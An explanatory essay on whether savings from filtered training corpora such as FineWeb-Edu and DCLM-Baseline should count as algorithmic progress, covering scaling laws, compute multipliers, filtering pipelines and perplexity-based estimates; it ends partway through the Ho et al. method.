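# Should better training data count as algorithmic progress in AI?

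## What does an estimate of algorithmic progress measure?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Researchers usually express it as the number of months in which the required computation halves, or the factor by which it drops each year. Forecasters combine this rate with the growth of computing budgets to project how capable future systems will be. Some of the savings come from better training text rather than better algorithms, and the people who produce and use these estimates disagree about whether those savings should count as algorithmic progress.

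### Training a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers build one by training a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a corpus, or body of text. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. The network then takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that could follow, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pretraining, and they follow it with shorter rounds of post-training, in which the model learns to answer questions or follow instructions. Most estimates of algorithmic progress cover only or mainly pretraining.

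Building a training corpus involves many decisions, and this work is called curation. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues drew 45% of their training text from one large collection of web pages, 30% from books, 10% from news and only 1% from Wikipedia. Before mixing sources, developers have to strip menus and boilerplate from raw pages, delete duplicates and discard documents they judge worthless. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps as standard.

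Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole training run takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation (a count here, not a speed). If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on, then training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains where the six comes from. Passing one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about twice as many, or four. Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team trained, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

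Researchers can score the result by how well the model predicts text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the tokens of a test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among seven equally likely tokens. Lower values are better for both measures. Both also depend on how the software splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models need care.

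Alternatively, researchers can test the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks. They usually report the share it gets right. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is a well-known example.

### The scaling law

Loss falls in a regular way as models and corpora grow. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

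L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, doubling the number of tokens reduces B/D^β by only about 18%.

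Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or a loss of about 1.94. Gopher, an older model, had four times as many parameters (280 billion) but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using nearly the same compute. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99. Chinchilla also scored 67.5% on MMLU, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. So developers can get a better model from the same compute by dividing it differently between parameters and tokens.

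D in this formula is the number of tokens, and a token from a chemistry textbook counts the same as one from a page of spam. The formula has no variable for how much a model can learn from each token, so the quality of the text can affect only the fitted constants, which are specific to the corpus the researchers used for training. Hoffmann's team repeated part of the analysis on a different web corpus and on computer code, and found that the best division of a compute budget between parameters and tokens hardly changed. That result doesn't show how good a model each corpus yields for the same compute. The best division may also be less stable than the result suggests, since *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the fit, cites later work in which better text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

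The formula's predictions also get worse as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the run it has to predict, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). Estimates of algorithmic progress often need such long extrapolations, because they depend on what an old method would have achieved with a compute budget that nobody gave it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

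Ten per cent more right answers on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten per cent lower perplexity. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses training compute as a common unit to rank improvements that different researchers had tested on different benchmarks. When a model trained with compute C scores higher with an improvement than without it, the paper estimates the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to reach the higher score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, which many people call a compute multiplier.

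The gain can also be measured by how much less compute the new method needs to reach the old score. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and the model gets 60% on a benchmark. The training compute is 6 × 5 billion × 100 billion, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A year later, a model of the same size trained with a new method reaches 60% after only 33 billion tokens. That takes 1 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the old amount, so the gain is 3×.

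The laboratory may have found a better optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into adjustments of the parameters, and kept the same corpus. Or it may have kept the same optimizer and filtered the corpus for educational quality, using a classifier to score web pages for teaching value and dropping the pages that score low.

| Recipe | Tokens to reach 60% | Training compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
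| Old optimizer, old text | 100 billion | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1× |
| New optimizer, old text | 33 billion | 1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3× |
| Old optimizer, filtered text | 33 billion | 1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3× |

The sum is the same in both cases. Its only inputs are a score and two amounts of compute, and none of them carries any trace of what the laboratory did. (The compute spent on running the filter does not appear either, because 6ND covers only the training of the model itself.)

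Real experiments show the same thing. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard architecture with a modified one on a fixed corpus and expresses the advantage as a compute multiplier. It also keeps the modified architecture and its training recipe fixed and compares training on FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages, with training on FineWeb-Edu, the subset kept by an educational-quality filter. Matching a set of reference scores from the older model GPT-3 would take about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute with FineWeb as with FineWeb-Edu. That figure is a projection from fitted curves, and multipliers based on benchmark accuracy fluctuate more than those based on loss. But the figure is in the same unit as the architecture multiplier, so anyone who adds up progress from a list of such multipliers could include both.

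Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference year or method. If the laboratory in the example uses the same 3 × 10²¹ FLOP as before with the new recipe, its effective compute is 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, because the old recipe would have needed that much to do as well. Multiplying the gains from several improvements can overstate their combined effect, because the improvements can overlap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a set of refinements to the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. The gains measured one at a time multiply to 3.5×, but the refinements together gave a gain of 1.3×.

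The step from 3 to 9 also assumes that a 3× gain at one compute budget is a 3× gain at every budget. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gain changes with the amount of training compute. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out that the estimate for such improvements may depend on the direction of comparison. The factor by which 2020 methods would need more compute to match a 2024 model may differ from the factor by which 2024 methods reduce the compute needed to match a 2020 model. Ho also notes that in image recognition, the estimated time for compute requirements to halve can differ by a factor of ten between performance thresholds.

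The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues examined further training on a carefully cleaned set of scientific and technical text. The same training produced a compute-equivalent gain of about 5× on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67× on mathematics benchmarks. This is also an early case of researchers applying the compute-equivalent gain to data, and they did not treat it as stretching the concept.

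### Progress as a residual

Most historical estimates come from comparing models that already exist. Analysts take the total improvement, subtract what additional compute explains, and label the rest algorithmic progress. Few people run controlled comparisons by retraining old models with one ingredient changed, and the largest models are too expensive to retrain this way.

Suppose a leading model of 2020 used 10²² FLOP and a leading model of 2023 used 10²⁴. From their scores, an analyst judges that 2020 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the later model. The improvement is then equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but actual compute grew only 100-fold. Dividing 10,000 by 100, which is the same as subtracting their logarithms, leaves a residual factor of 100, or about 4.6× per year over three years. Economists estimate productivity growth in much the same way, as the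 growth in output left over after accounting for labour and capital.

The best-known estimate of this kind, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute requirement halves about every eight months. Such studies use different statistical methods but similar information about each model. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho writes that an analyst must know each model's training compute, some measure of its capabilities, and its release date, but he does not list its training data. If a 2023 model beats a 2020 model because its developers cleaned their web pages more carefully, the improvement is therefore counted in the residual, along with the effect of any change to the architecture.

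An estimate of algorithmic progress also includes errors in the estimates of models' compute, and any skill that models have gained at benchmarks but not at the work the benchmarks stand for. Differences between companies can be mistaken for progress too. Ho's example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4. It performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If we treated that as a trend, it would be a fivefold gain per month, or 5¹² per year, a factor of more than 200 million. That number is not credible, and Ho doesn't believe it, but it shows how little we can learn about causes from the method alone.

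Researchers can also estimate algorithmic progress from the bottom up, by training models with and without particular innovations and adding up the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) does this for changes in architecture and training method. This kind of estimate has no unexplained remainder that could include gains from better data unnoticed, so researchers have to decide whether to count them. The paper includes a figure for data, taken from earlier literature rather than from its own experiments.

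A residual includes gains from better data unless someone removes them, and there are three views on how to treat those gains. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts them, grouping algorithms, data quality and training techniques together as sources of compute savings "often called algorithmic progress", although Ho now prefers the wider label software progress and thinks the older name is probably a misnomer. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), would rather report data separately from compute and algorithms, because he believes it accounts for a large fraction of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* excludes data by measuring algorithmic progress "at fixed data and size", using records from a public competition to train a small model to a set loss as fast as possible. All contestants use the same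 data, so none of their gains can come from better text.

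## How does filtering a web corpus save training compute?

Every token takes the same amount of compute to train on, so a developer who removes the pages a model learns least from can reach the same score with fewer tokens and less compute. Developers apply the filters with the largest measured effect late in building a corpus, but several earlier steps also change how much a model learns from each token.

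### From crawl to corpus

Most public corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied web pages since 2007 and releases a new snapshot every month or two. The April 2024 snapshot covers 2.7 billion pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 snapshots into the FineWeb corpus. Their company, Hugging Face, published a longer account online as *FineWeb*.

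The FineWeb team first had to extract the text from the HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made plain text, but it keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate, so the team ran a more careful extraction program on the raw pages. On one snapshot, the ready-made text came to about 254 billion tokens and the re-extracted text to about 200 billion, and the smaller set produced the better model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) also found that better extraction improved the model. With Common Crawl's own text, its test model averaged 20.7 points over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. With either of two better extractors, it scored above 24.

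The next filters take little compute. The FineWeb team removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept pages that a classifier labeled as English, and applied rules against repetitive or garbled text, which left 36 trillion tokens. To find more rules, they compared a better and a worse version of the same snapshot and looked for statistics that separated the two. One of these rules drops a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes short lists and layout text such as "Home" and "Sign up". Three such rules together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

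Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. FineWeb's method, MinHash, starts by breaking each page into overlapping five-word sequences. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that looks random, and the software keeps only the smallest number for the page. If two pages share a fraction s of their sequences, the chance that their smallest numbers agree is also s. The software repeats this with 112 hash functions, sorts the results into 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The chance of that is

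1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

For pages that share half their sequences it is about 5%. At three quarters it is 77%, and at 85% it is 98.8%.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. Penedo and colleagues got better results from deduplicating each of the 96 snapshots separately than from deduplicating them all against one another. The latter left only 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them did little better than one trained on text with no deduplication. In one snapshot from 2013, the procedure had removed 90% of the text, and the 10% that remained was worse than what it had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages had tended to reappear in later snapshots, so the procedure removed them, while junk had often survived because nothing else matched it.

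| Stage of the FineWeb pipeline | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, language filter, first set of rules | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (the result is FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational-quality filter (the result is FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

The table understates how much of the web a strict pipeline discards, because it starts after the language filter. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran standard filters on a random sample of Common Crawl. The English filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. A full set of rules left 13%, and a pipeline that also included deduplication and a quality classifier left 2.1%.

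Finally, developers often mix in sources from outside the crawl, such as Wikipedia, books and code. Whether this helps depends on how good the web text already is. In *DataComp-LM*, replacing a third of the text with such sources raised the score of C4, a corpus from 2019, from 23.7 to 25.9. The same change lowered the score of the team's own filtered corpus from 31.1 to 29.9.

### How FineWeb-Edu selects its pages

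To filter for educational quality, developers must grade every page. Grading them all with a large language model would take too much compute. Running the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, would take roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 600 times the compute of the longest training run in the study.

Penedo and colleagues used Llama 3 to grade 460,000 random web pages from one snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompt has the model add up the grade one point at a time. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and its third if it suits school use and introduces key concepts from the curriculum. The fifth is for pages that are outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school. The team aimed the prompt at school level to keep the model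 from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers.

They then trained a small classifier to predict the grades. It consists of an existing embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression that converts those numbers into a grade. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of the graded pages and checked it on the remaining 50,000. With a pass mark of 3, the classifier reached an F1 score of 82%, which takes into account both pages wrongly accepted and pages wrongly rejected, judged against Llama 3's grades. Only a training run could show whether the accepted pages make a better model.

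The classifier accepted 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about a twelfth.

The team tested each step of the pipeline with ablations, experiments that change one thing and compare the results. Here they changed only the text. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and the same architecture, and the models in each comparison trained on the same number of tokens. For each version of the corpus, the team trained two models on different random samples, with different random starting values, and averaged their scores. Models trained on 28 billion tokens in most tests of filters and on 350 billion in the final comparison of corpora.

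In the long training run, the MMLU score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, Hugging Face saw the score fall slightly.

The paper shows most of the other results only as curves. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison with a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and gives a score for each benchmark.

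| Benchmark | What it tests | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 59.18 | 69.95 | +10.77 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25.17 | 34.56 | +9.39 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 22.20 | 25.20 | +3.00 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 28.84 | 31.80 | +2.96 |
| WinoGrande | Whom or what a pronoun refers to | 55.64 | 55.56 | −0.08 |
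| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 42.91 | 42.17 | −0.74 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 38.95 | 38.13 | −0.82 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 73.29 | 72.14 | −1.15 |
| CommonSenseQA | Everyday general knowledge | 34.32 | 31.53 | −2.79 |

The average rises from 42.3 to 44.6, but five of the nine scores fall, although the fall on WinoGrande is too small to mean anything. All the gains are on tests of science and academic knowledge. With a stricter pass mark, above 3, Hugging Face got higher scores on knowledge and reasoning tests but much lower ones on HellaSwag and PIQA, so the pass mark of 3 was a compromise.

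### What the filter cost

Running the classifier over FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, processors widely used for AI. The paper doesn't report the compute used for a single ablation, but the online account allows an estimate. The team trained 192 models of about the same size on 27 billion tokens each, using a little over 60,000 H100 hours in total, or about 310 per model. The classification pass therefore took as many H100 hours as about 19 short ablation runs. A 350-billion-token run takes about 13 times as long as a short one, or around 4,000 H100 hours, so the pass used about one and a half times as many hours as one of these longer runs. If the chips worked at the same rate as in training, the pass used between 5 and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

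The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the compute used to run the filter, which for a single small model is more than the filter saves. Suppose the filter gives a gain of 1.5×, close to the figure that an earlier comparison of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu projected. Each run then needs a third less compute, and the filter has saved as much compute as it used once it has replaced 18,000 hours of training on unfiltered text. That is a small amount for a company that trains large models, and anyone can reuse the filtered corpus for free. Filtering also takes less compute than it used to. Wang and colleagues use fastText, a much simpler classifier that looks only at words and short word sequences, and report that it can process 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU.

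### Why the model needs fewer tokens

Filtering saves compute partly by removing tokens that would hardly improve the model, such as cookie notices, keyword lists and the hundredth copy of a template. If a third of a corpus were useful and the rest worthless, a perfect filter would cut the compute needed to reach the same performance by a factor of three.

But judging by these benchmarks, models do learn from the pages that FineWeb-Edu's filter rejects, though less per token than from the pages it keeps. The filter rejects eleven twelfths of the text, so if the rejected pages had been worthless, the gain would have been about 12×. The projected gain is nearer 1.5×.

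The filter also moves the corpus closer to the material the tests cover. Penedo and colleagues grouped pages by topic and found that the classifier strongly favours education, history and culture over business, entertainment and travel. They also compared models trained on each corpus with the same compute, measuring their perplexity on different kinds of text, where a lower score means better prediction. On research papers from the arXiv server, perplexity was 32.3 for the FineWeb model and 23.4 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On Wikipedia's mathematics pages, the scores were 12.7 and 9.9. The FineWeb-Edu model did worse on Reddit posts, scoring 29.9 compared with 23.8 for the FineWeb model, and its perplexity on one set of tweets was more than twice as high. The filter therefore saves compute for developers who care mostly about science questions, but it could raise the compute needed for a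 chatbot that has to follow slang.

A filter could also raise scores by favouring pages that contain the test questions. To check for this, Li, Fang and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions and answers from their filtered corpus and trained again. Scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on HellaSwag, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the gains from filtering on those two tests.

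### DataComp-LM

Before 2024 it was hard to tell how much a corpus contributed to a model, because researchers usually compared models that also differed in architecture, training settings and compute. *DataComp-LM* removes those differences. Participants receive a pool of up to 15.7 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of 240 trillion, and choose what to keep. They then train a standard model with a fixed recipe and score it on 53 tasks. The experiments come in five sizes, from 412 million parameters and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 6.9 billion parameters and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Corpora that did well in the small experiments generally did well in larger ones. Across ten curation methods, the results for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.98.

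The team compared several ways of choosing pages by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection. Text filtered only by rules and deduplication scored 27.5 on the 22-task average, which they call CORE. Using PageRank to keep the pages that other sites link to most lowered the score to 26.1. Asking a language model whether each page would be helpful gave 28.6. A fastText classifier, one of the simplest methods tested, scored highest at 30.2.

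The examples of good text used to train the classifier made a large difference. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instruction-and-answer pairs and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team kept the top 10% of pages by this classifier's score, and looser cut-offs of 15% and 20% did worse. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training text. A forum post with a question followed by an explanation is much closer to the format of most benchmarks than an encyclopaedia article is, even though the article may be better written.

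The resulting corpus is DCLM-Baseline, with 3.8 trillion tokens. The authors make two claims about the compute it saves:

- A model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 7B with 7 times less compute.
- A model of the same size, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute.

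The first claim is true of MMLU, but Llama 2 had the higher average over all 53 tasks, 34.1 against 31.8. The runs in the second comparison differ in much more than the filter. The larger run added code and mathematics corpora, used a special data mixture towards the end, and averaged the weights of two models. Meta had also trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than would make the best use of compute for a model of that size. Developers do this to get a small model that is cheap to run. The last few trillion tokens add little, so matching such a model with a shorter run is easier than the factor of 6.6 makes it look.

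### From a benchmark score to a compute multiplier

An ablation shows how much higher a model scores at equal compute when it is trained on the filtered corpus. To convert that into a compute-equivalent gain, we need to know how much more compute a model trained on the unfiltered corpus would need to reach the same score.

Training curves sometimes show the saving directly. Penedo and colleagues report that a model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and that the same model needed about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, another public web corpus, for a similar score. For a fixed model size, compute is proportional to tokens, so training on FineWeb-Edu took about 8× less compute (300/38).

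More often, models trained on the old corpus never reach the new score, so we have to extrapolate. *DataComp-LM* contains enough figures for an example. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and on DCLM-Baseline, using about 138 billion tokens (5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP) in one run on each corpus and twice as many tokens in another.

On FineWeb-Edu, doubling the tokens raised the CORE score from 38.7 to 41.9, or by 3.2 points. DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 with the smaller number of tokens, which is 5.4 points more than FineWeb-Edu at equal compute. If every doubling is worth 3.2 points, FineWeb-Edu would need 5.4/3.2, or about 1.7, doublings to catch up. The compute-equivalent gain is then

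2^(5.4/3.2) ≈ 3.2

The same calculation works for the other scores and for the longer run. EXTENDED is the average over all 53 tasks.

| Score | FineWeb-Edu, 138B | FineWeb-Edu, 276B | DCLM-Baseline, 138B | DCLM-Baseline, 276B | Gain at 138B | Gain at 276B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 38.7 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| MMLU | 26.3 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| EXTENDED | 22.1 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 31.8 | 2.3× | 8.2× |

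DCLM-Baseline with 138 billion tokens beat FineWeb-Edu with 276 billion on all three scores, so we can conclude without extrapolating that the gain at that point is more than 2×. FineWeb-Edu is itself a filtered corpus, so this is the gain of one filter over another.

The larger figures are much less certain. The 8.2× assumes that FineWeb-Edu would keep gaining 2.4 points per doubling for three more doublings, but the team measured only one. If the true rate were 3.4 points, the gain would be 4.4×. The MMLU figures are weak for a different reason: the shorter FineWeb-Edu run scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model's progress just above that level is a poor guide to its later progress.

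More careful studies use several compute budgets and repeat each run. In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026) that paired each corpus with each model recipe, Patel and Han also adjusted the model's size at each budget. They then looked for the smallest budget at which a model trained on a new corpus matched the score of one trained on the old corpus. Comparisons like the one above add tokens without enlarging the model, which makes the old corpus look somewhat worse than it is.

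### How far apart are web corpora?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes from the same study, *DataComp-LM*, that most historical web corpora are within about 3× of one another in compute efficiency, at budgets from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. This seems to conflict with a factor of 6.6 or 7.

The 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on 138 billion tokens from each of the older corpora, scored 34.2 on CORE with C4, 35.0 with Dolma, 35.3 with RedPajama and 36.9 with RefinedWeb. In the worked example, doubling compute raised the score by between 3.2 points (on FineWeb-Edu) and 4.8 points (on DCLM-Baseline). At those rates, the 2.7 points between C4 and RefinedWeb are equivalent to only 1.5× to 1.8× more compute. C4 came out in 2019 and RefinedWeb in 2023, so on this measure, four years of better extraction, rules and deduplication reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of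 two.

The classifier then added more than that in one step. It scored 41.0 points at the same scale, 6.8 above C4, which is equivalent to a compute saving of roughly 2.7× to 4.4×. The two findings are compatible because the corpora within 3× of one another are mostly older ones without a strong quality classifier, and the factors of 6.6 and 7 come from comparing whole models, which differed in more than their training text. The 3× figure is the better guide to how much data contributed to progress up to 2023, and a larger one may apply from 2024.

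### Corpora since 2024

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both depend on someone's idea of good text, expressed in a grading prompt or a choice of examples. Wang and colleagues wanted to test such ideas before building a corpus on them. Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, which is too much to repeat for dozens of candidate texts. They instead took a model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and trained it on another 10 billion, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mixture. The change in benchmark scores shows whether the text helps, and each test takes about 110 H100 hours.

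A fastText classifier trained on examples chosen this way, including textbooks, highly graded web pages and instruction data, filtered FineWeb to produce Ultra-FineWeb, which has about 1 trillion English tokens. In the nine-benchmark comparison, Ultra-FineWeb averaged 45.9, against 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for FineWeb. It also avoided most of FineWeb-Edu's losses on individual benchmarks. CommonSenseQA, which had dropped from 34.3 with FineWeb to 31.5 with FineWeb-Edu, rose to 36.5, and only HellaSwag stayed below its FineWeb score, by 0.15 points. Better examples evidently reduced the trade-off between school knowledge and everyday knowledge.

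When the team selected more strictly, keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted, the average recovered to 46.3, but scores were 2.1 points lower than with FineWeb on PIQA and 1.5 points lower on HellaSwag. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped only the first time. Wang and colleagues also predict that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens would score 86% on MMLU with their corpus, up from 71% with their earlier training mixture. They extrapolated from models of at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the prediction is weak evidence for a gain of that size.

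By 2026 researchers were also using large models' grades to train small classifiers for languages with much less text than English. For *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), researchers had a 32-billion-parameter model grade 700,000 Portuguese documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained small classifiers to imitate those grades on a corpus of about 320 billion tokens. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes the same approach for about 90 billion tokens of Hindi.

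Some researchers now think that filtering English web pages by a single grade has gone too far. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CuraWeb* that such filtering narrows the range of topics and discards rare knowledge. Ordinary rules cause some of this loss before any classifier runs. For example, a rule that rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters rejects pages full of formulas. The usual rules would have kept 32.6% of the documents in the study. The researchers' version, which exempts mathematics, science and code pages from this stage, kept 87.3%. That difference alone doesn't show that the extra pages are worth training on, since looser rules also admit more junk.

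So the pipeline scores the pages again. A small model rates each document on nine qualities, including coherence, knowledge and reasoning, and the pipeline removes any document that scores too low on any of four basic ones. A second round of deduplication compares documents by meaning, to catch pages such as tax calculators for different states, which share a template but differ in their numbers. The last step samples documents by both quality and diversity, so that the best ones appear more often without crowding out whole subjects. The resulting 2 trillion tokens gave a 3-billion-parameter model an average gain of 1.8% over strong existing corpora, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline.

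This gain came from a corpus that deliberately keeps a wider range of the web. Mohri and colleagues go further and find that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all, which would limit the savings in this section to smaller training runs.

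## What do perplexity-based estimates do with better data?

In some perplexity-based studies, researchers train every model on the same data, so filtering can't contribute to the estimate of progress. In others, they compare published models that different groups trained on different corpora. These estimates include only part of the gains from filtering, and a filter that makes a model more useful can even lower them.

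### Fixing the training data

The fixed-data approach was first used on image classifiers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute networks built after AlexNet (2012) needed to match its accuracy on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. By 2019 the requirement had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. All the networks learned from the same images, so better data explains none of this drop.

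Hernandez and Brown report a gain in "data efficiency", by which they mean that newer networks needed fewer epochs, or passes through the training images. The images stay the same, so this is an improvement in the model rather than the data. The total gain also depends on how many unnecessary epochs AlexNet's developers ran. If they had stopped after 62, the total would have been 30×.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published ImageNet results instead of re-running old networks. They estimate that compute requirements halve every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. All the models were tested on the same images, but some were trained on far more images than others, so the formula has a separate term for training set size. It has no term for image quality. The estimate therefore excludes growth in the quantity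 of data but would include improvements in its quality.

There is little sign that data quality contributed much. The formula lets progress over time act through compute, data, or both. Each year of progress was equivalent to about 101% more compute but only 38% more data, and the interval for data runs from −47% to 134%. Better images should have mainly raised the data figure, but its interval is too wide to rule out a contribution from them.

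The cleanest fixed-data design for language is the NanoGPT speedrun, the competition that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* draws on. Contestants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a loss of at most 3.28 on held-out FineWeb text, using eight H100 chips. The rules in *modded nanogpt*, the competition's code repository, let them change the batch size, sequence length or attention structure, but not "the underlying streams of tokens", so they can't replace FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu.

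METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that time the contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 31. The early records mostly applied techniques that researchers elsewhere already knew, so this speedup overstates the pace of discovery. METR attributes a 6.7× speedup to ideas imported directly from papers and libraries, 3.0× to adapted ideas, and 1.6× to ideas invented in the competition.

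*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore treats the gain of about 30× as progress since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That is about 1.6× a year over seven years. The essay also tries to estimate the effect of what the rules exclude. Better text, fewer repeated passes over it and a better choice of corpus size might together add another factor of ten, raising the rate to about 2.2× a year. But that factor depends on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and on one benchmark, HellaSwag. The essay's guess for text quality alone is 2× to 4×.

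### The estimate by Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues did not hold the training text constant. They collected perplexity scores for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they tested themselves. About 231 models had all the data the analysis needed, which was perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training corpus size. The models date from 2012 to 2023. The test texts are Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) and newspaper text (Penn Treebank).

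The analysis starts from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaces parameters N and tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication Y:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates. If β′ were 0.7, effective data would double every year, since e^0.7 is about 2. A developer could then get the same data term in the loss with half as many tokens as a year earlier. The preferred formula leaves out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because Ho and colleagues couldn't estimate it reliably. Including it hardly changed the result.

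Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(α′ + β′) years.

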